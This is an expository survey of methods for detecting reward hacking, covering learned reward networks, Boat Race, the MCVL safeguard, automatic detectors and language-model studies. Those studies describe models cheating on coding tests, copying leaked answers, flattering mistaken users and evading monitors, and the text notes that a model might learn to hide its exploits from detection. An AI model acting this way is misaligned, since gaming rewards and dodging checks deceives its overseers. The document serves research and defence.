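| 25 | 3.92 | 3.87 |

Plotting the value of the second-best action over time, alongside that of the best, would show the loop's value approaching the best action's. This early warning appears only after the exploit's reward has entered the table. It also would not have helped with the traffic agents, because the abrupt change occurred between separately trained networks of different sizes, not during the training of one network.

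Pan and colleagues proposed comparing the actions of a suspect agent with those of a smaller, trusted one. They tried three such detectors on five tasks. Guessing would score 50%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Rewards that are themselves learned

When designers can't write a reward down, they often train a network to predict it from human behaviour or judgements. That network has errors of its own, which carry over into the action values of an agent trained on it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue for inspecting the reward network directly. This avoids confusing a bad reward with an agent's failure to learn, and researchers can do it before training any agent, on situations that no agent has reached.

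Michaud and colleagues trained reward networks on the true rewards from an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from inconsistent people. In one grid, the goal is a block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received images from before and after each move. They measured how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The correct rule also needs the first image, because it shows where the goal was before the agent covered it.

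They suspected that the network had learned a simpler rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. To test this, they made images by hand. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. With a second goal in view, the output was close to 0, even though the agent had just reached the first. With many goals, the output was negative.

On the original grid, the wrong rule gives nearly the right reward because the agent can only make the goal block disappear by standing on it. Values learned from this reward should therefore be nearly right, and a heatmap would show a normal slope up to the goal. Even on a grid with two goals, where the network's outputs were badly off, agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe a map where agents trained on the learned reward would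 fail, because touching one object removes all the goal blocks. The agent would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

When the researchers applied the same approach to Atari by blurring different parts of the screen, they unexpectedly found that the Seaquest reward network relied mostly on the score display. The Breakout network relied on the ball, because Breakout updates its score one step too late to be useful. Without the score on screen, the Seaquest network's predictions became very noisy, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

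These methods detect changes in the reward network's output even when the changes don't matter to an agent, such as potential-based shaping or multiplying every reward by a constant. They can also miss faults, and the paper warns against a false sense of security.

Exact action values can help separate harmful differences from harmless ones, at least on small maps. For the grid with the goal-removing object, a researcher could run value iteration on the learned reward and follow the arrows. If the episode continues after the goals disappear, the network outputs about 1 at every later step, for a discounted return of about 10 at γ = 0.9. Covering a goal that ends the episode returns only 1. The arrows would therefore lead to the object from almost everywhere on a small map, showing that this fault in the reward changes what an agent does.

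## Checking the values against an independent measure of the task

The arrows on a small map can show that a faulty reward changes the agent's behaviour, but not whether the change is for the worse. Judging that requires a measure of the task that was not used in the agent's training. Leike and colleagues gave each of their gridworlds such a measure alongside the written reward. This *performance function* scores what the designers want, and the agent never receives it.

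### The hidden score in Boat Race

In Boat Race, the gridworld with arrow tiles on a ring, the performance function counts laps by subtracting the agent's anticlockwise movement from its clockwise movement over a 100-step episode. Under the written reward, the agent gains 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 for every step.

Suppose the ring has eight cells, with an arrow on every second one. An agent that sails round it enters an arrow cell 50 times in an episode, for a return of 150 − 100 = 50, and completes 12.5 laps. An agent that steps back and forth over a single arrow also earns 50, but completes no laps.

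Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow, a deep Q-learning agent, with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The agent went back and forth, which earned it a high return but scored badly on the performance function.

The action values can be calculated from the rules. With Leike and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the end of the episode, entering an arrow is worth 50.8 under the written reward, whether the agent then sails on or turns back. The hidden measure counts each clockwise move as +1 and each anticlockwise move as −1. Under it, sailing on is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, about 200 times as much as going back and forth, which is worth 1/(1 + 0.99) = 0.5.

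### Learned reward and true score on Atari

Atari games come with a score, which researchers can hide from the agent and use as the independent measure. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did this with value-based agents on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They blanked out the score on the screen and trained a reward network on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons, preferring the clip with the higher score, and in the others people made them. The agent was an extension of the deep Q-network that also learned from an expert's play, and its only reward was the reward network's prediction.

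"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" checks its reward network by plotting the network's total reward for a stretch of play against the true score for the same stretch. If the two differ only by a scale factor and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. In the driving game Enduro the points came close to a line, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the totals from the network trained on human feedback didn't distinguish one covered tile from two over 25 steps, but they matched the score well over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge the totals matched the score poorly, partly because people had marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise.

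Ibarz and colleagues saw exploitation when they took a reward network from a successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The published curves show one run per game. When the network kept learning alongside the agent, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

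Ibarz and colleagues did not plot action values, but the collapse would probably not have been visible in such a plot. Action values estimate the predicted reward still to come, so they should have risen as the predicted reward rose. Plots are also harder to interpret when the reward network keeps learning. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the network's output every 100,000 steps, so a value of 5 could represent different amounts of reward at different times.

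An agent can score poorly for reasons other than exploiting its reward. Ibarz and colleagues list several: the reward network may fit its data badly, the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward, and annotators may make mistakes or want something other than points. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart gave an easy hit. Whether this is an exploit depends on whether the annotators' preferences or the game's score defines the task.

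### Mapping the difference

A *difference map* shows where an agent's behaviour scores higher under the written reward than under the independent measure. To make one, a researcher fixes the agent's policy, evaluates it from each state under both, and colours the state by the difference between the two totals. In a simulator, the researcher can compute both totals from the same runs.

In the corridor, the independent measure gives 10 for reaching cell 13 and nothing for entering cell 0. For the trained agent at γ = 0.9, the gap is 4.74, 5.26, 4.74 and 4.26 in cells 0 to 3, and zero from cell 4 onwards. The map therefore marks exactly the cells from which the agent never finishes. The ordinary heatmap is brightest in the cell beside the goal.

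Both evaluations must use the agent's own policy. If the researcher instead subtracted the best possible value under the measure, the gap in cell 3 would be only 4.26 − 3.87 = 0.39, even though the agent achieves nothing from that cell.

Subtraction also requires both totals to be in the same units, and laps can't be subtracted from points. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the agent's policy with a second one, such as an earlier version of the agent or a demonstration by the designers, and checking only whether each measure rises or falls between the two. Opryshko and colleagues define exploitation as raising the written return while lowering the intended one. Here the independent measure stands in for the intended reward. The table compares the corridor's looping agent with one that always walks right.

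| Cell | Change under the written reward | Change under the independent measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.91 | −2.82 |
| 1 | +2.13 | −3.14 |
| 2 | +1.25 | −3.49 |
| 3 | +0.39 | −3.87 |
| 4 to 12 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher should also look for states where only the measure changes. In Boat Race, an agent that switches from sailing to going back and forth stops completing laps, but its written return stays at 50, so the switch does not meet the definition of exploitation.

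The number of runs needed depends mainly on how random the outcomes are. On the pit experiment's grid, where moves have predictable effects, one run for each of the 100 action values is enough. If outcomes were random and returns had a standard deviation of 2, an average with a standard error of 0.1 would take 400 runs per action, or 40,000 for the whole map. Learning a second table from the same experience takes less computation. Its updates use the independent measure in place of the reward and the agent's own choice as the next action. The agent must never act on this table, and its entries can contain the same kinds of estimation error as any learned values.

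There may be no independent measure of the task outside a simulator. According to Leike and colleagues, the intended reward for real tasks exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designers want. Each of their own performance functions fits a single environment. Designers can sometimes add a sensor or ask people to judge samples of behaviour. Making 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, and covers less than 1% of the agent's steps. A measure also stops being independent once designers use it to train or tune the agent. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained using the performance function would not count as progress.

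### An automatic check based on the agent's own values

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), a safeguard by Opryshko and colleagues, uses the agent's current estimates in place of the independent measure. It applies an idea that AI safety researchers had long discussed, that an agent should judge any change to itself by its current values. An agent that values moving a box up would then reject experience that would teach it to push the box down, however much reward that experience brought.

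MCVL trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each state, alongside the action values. If the agent takes a step and the reward differs from the prediction by at least a small threshold, the program carries out a check:

1. It copies the agent's networks twice. One copy trains on the stored experience alone, and the other trains for the same number of updates with the new step added to every batch.
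2. It freezes the agent's current reward model and action values, which together form the scorer.
3. It runs the policies of both copies from the same starting states and scores them.
4. It stores the new step if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps is

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

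where $\hat R$ is the frozen reward model and Q the frozen action values. In the gridworlds, each copy trained for 5,000 updates, n was 30 and γ was 0.95. The final action value therefore had a weight of only 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, and most of the score came from the reward model.

Several details of the method came from failures in early versions. Opryshko and colleagues first compared a single forecast with the current policy, but the forecast sometimes did better just because it had trained for longer. With short runs, an exploiting policy that stood still could outscore a better one that had to cross low-reward cells first. The program also sometimes missed a second exploit in the same episode because no stored experience connected that exploit to the start, so a rejection now restarts the episode.

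### The check in Box Moving

Box Moving, the gridworld in which arrows move a box up or down, illustrates the check. For this example, suppose that stepping on an up-arrow gives a reward of 1 and stepping on a down-arrow gives −1. The agent first trains on a safe version of the grid, where the bottom cell gives no reward. In the full version, it steps onto that cell and receives the spurious reward of 5. The check begins because the reward model predicted 0.

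The copy that trains without this step keeps alternating between two up-arrows, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The copy that trains with it learns to alternate between the bottom cell and a down-arrow beside it. Under the written reward, this is worth (5 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95²) = 41.5, so an ordinary Q-learning agent would switch to it.

The frozen reward model still predicts 0 for the bottom cell. Over 30 steps, the up-arrow policy scores 15.7 and the other policy scores −7.7. Even the highest possible final action value, 20, would add only 4.3 to the lower score, so MCVL discards the step.

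If the +5 is at the top, the unexpected reward triggers the same check. The copy that learns from it still moves the box upwards, so its score does not fall and MCVL keeps the step. In the experiment that tested this, the agent kept these steps and learned the best policy.

### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a mistaken source of reward.

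| Task | Mistaken reward |
| --- | --- |
| Box Moving | A cell at the bottom earns 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every plant look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks earn 10 instead of costing 1 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps earns 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hitting the ground hard at speed earns a bonus |
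| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Running fast with the front tip low earns a bonus |

Across ten seeds per method, the ordinary agents learned to exploit the rewards. In all seven cases, MCVL's final performance on the intended task was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. Its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. An agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL was not succeeding simply by blocking all change.

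The Tomato Watering result is weaker than the others because MCVL prevented exploitation there only when the scoring runs used a model of the environment that tracked which plants were actually wet. The agent itself did not have that model, which is an independent source of information about the task. In the other main experiments, the scoring runs used the environment's true rules, although in Box Moving a learned model of those rules worked equally well.

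Opryshko and colleagues also varied the method to find out which parts mattered:

- Discarding every step with a surprising reward, without any forecast, also threw away useful experience, and the agent didn't reach the best performance.
- Replacing the rewards of rejected steps with a penalty worked less well than discarding them. The stored penalties also stopped the forecasts from learning the exploit, which made later exploits harder to detect.
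- Forecasts that were too short slowed the learning of exploits but did not prevent it.
- Drawing ten supervisors instead of one in Absent Supervisor made detection less consistent, although the change was purely visual.

In the most revealing comparison, the researchers removed the check, froze the reward model after its initial training, and let the agent learn from the model's predictions. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so in those tasks a reward model trained on clean data was enough. In Tomato Watering the comparison was unfair, because without a check the agent had no access to the more accurate environment model. In the remaining task, Absent Supervisor, MCVL kept up with the agent trained on the true reward, but nine of the ten unchecked runs ended below that agent's worst run. The results therefore support the method as a whole,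 but only Absent Supervisor clearly shows the benefit of the forecasts.

MCVL also takes more computation. With the gridworld settings, each check needs 10,000 training updates and 1,200 steps of scoring. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual on Reacher and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah.

### The guarantee and the need for clean data

MCVL has a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of its scorer. If the score of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects a step when learning from it would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, and accepts it when learning from it would raise that return by more than 2ε. This holds because errors of at most ε in each score can reverse the order of two policies only if their true returns are within 2ε of each other.

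When the scoring runs follow the environment's true rules and randomness averages out, Opryshko and colleagues show that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the action values, both relative to the intended reward. With the gridworld settings, this is $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. If the reward model is wrong by up to 0.1 and the action values by up to 2, ε is at most 2.0 and the guarantee covers changes larger than 4.0. In the Box Moving example, where the best policy is worth 20, that would allow a loss of a fifth in a single decision, and the bound does not stop smaller losses from adding up over many decisions. Opryshko and colleagues expect the practical margin to be narrower, because both forecasts share the same scorer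 and many of its errors should cancel.

ε measures distance from the intended reward, so designers cannot find out how large ε is without some independent measure of the task.

The scorer learns the task from its initial data, which must be free of exploitation. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions without the exploit. For the robots, they used random movements, which were very unlikely to trigger it. In Box Moving, some runs avoided exploitation with 100 initial training steps, and all did with 300. With no initial training, MCVL behaved like an ordinary agent.

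Because of this requirement, the check cannot catch some of the most familiar exploits. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, the boat-racing video game on which Boat Race is based, where an agent repeatedly collects boosts instead of following the course. If the initial data includes the reward for boosts, the reward model learns it and the check will not reject a policy that exploits it. Boat Race was not among their tasks, but the same reasoning applies, since the reward model would learn even from random sailing that arrows give a reward of 3. Data from random movement in the corridor would likewise include the reward for entering cell 0.

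### Other automatic detectors

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and tested them across 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Three of the algorithms (the deep Q-network, Rainbow and the actor-critic method SAC) learn action values, but none of the detectors uses them.

| Detector | What it examines | Needs a true objective |
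| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification gaming | Ratio of written reward to true reward | Yes |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation between written and true reward | Yes |
| Reward tampering | Unusual statistics and sudden jumps in reward | No |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of actions | No |
| Exploitation patterns | Extreme scores | No |
| Wireheading | Interference with the code that computes reward | No |

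Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 459 of them (21.3%) contained exploitation. The detectors caught about 375 of these cases (81.7%) and raised about 100 false alarms, so 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Shihab and colleagues also report trends from another 13,091 episodes, but the detectors labelled those themselves, so the trends don't measure the detectors' accuracy.

The two detectors that use the true objective contributed most. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines the two percentages, from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any other detector left it at 0.79 or higher. Shihab and colleagues asked a panel of three researchers and two practitioners to agree on the true objective for each environment. They acknowledge that the approach has limited use where people disagree about the objective.

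*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 approaches to detecting exploitation in language models. They use signals such as output probabilities, internal activations and written reasoning, but none uses action values. MCVL uses action values to select which experience an agent may learn from, but it does not inspect a finished set of values for exploits.

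None of these works measures how often a person or a program detects reward exploitation from a plot of action values. In the user studies of value plots, Groß and colleagues instead asked people to find weak regions of a policy, and Septon and colleagues asked them to rank an agent's priorities. Researchers could measure detection on gridworlds like Leike and colleagues', where the hidden performance functions would supply the correct answers.

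### Language models

Value plots are harder to apply to language models, because many of the training methods keep no value network. Two common ones, RLOO and GRPO, instead compare the rewards of several answers sampled for the same prompt. PPO usually trains a critic, but the critic estimates a single state value for the text so far, not a value for each possible next word.

A critic's estimates can only be as informative as the reward they predict. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, studied models that learned to agree with mistaken users, pad their answers or cheat on coding tests. They found that genuine and exploitative answers overlap heavily at high reward. In one test, they compared three ways of telling the two apart, using 500 answers of each kind, all with a reward above 0.85.

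| Average score | Genuine answers | Exploitative answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The narrow gap in the first row shows that neither a high reward nor an accurate estimate of that reward can separate these two groups. It does not indicate how common such exploits are, because Beigi and colleagues chose answers for their similar rewards.

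The auditor in the last row is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations. It trained against a second language model that tried to earn high rewards without being detected. Beigi and colleagues used the auditor to reduce suspicious rewards while training Llama-3.1-8B. Cheating on coding tasks fell from 56.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.4%, and the share of problems solved on held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit did not always detect another, and did only slightly better than chance when either the training or the test involved coding.

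Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use a curve closer to a value plot. They cut off a model's reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and plot the average written reward of the answers against the share of the reasoning used. A state value also gives the expected reward from each point in an episode, but it assumes that the agent continues with its usual policy, whereas here the model has to stop and answer. The method doesn't need a value network because it estimates the expected reward from sampled answers.

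The method relies on exploits being easier than the real task. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward after very little reasoning, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning. The area under the curve is larger when the expected reward rises earlier. If the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 after 10% of the reasoning, the area is 0.9, and if it jumps after 90%, the area is 0.1. An answer counts as suspicious if its area exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning. This threshold assumes the original model did not cheat, much as MCVL assumes clean initial data.

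Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer to a maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. They compared their method with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. With leaked answers, their method reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, their method scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. Their method also helped to find the ID-number loophole, which a language model identified when the researchers asked it to compare answers grouped by area.

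A large area can also occur without exploitation, when a model reaches the answer to an easy question early and keeps writing. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore had to use an independent test to establish which answers were exploits. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model then failed, or checked its answer again without the loophole. They also advise caution about penalising large areas during training, because they expect that a model would learn to produce the exploit only at the end of its full reasoning, and its curve would then match that of genuine work.
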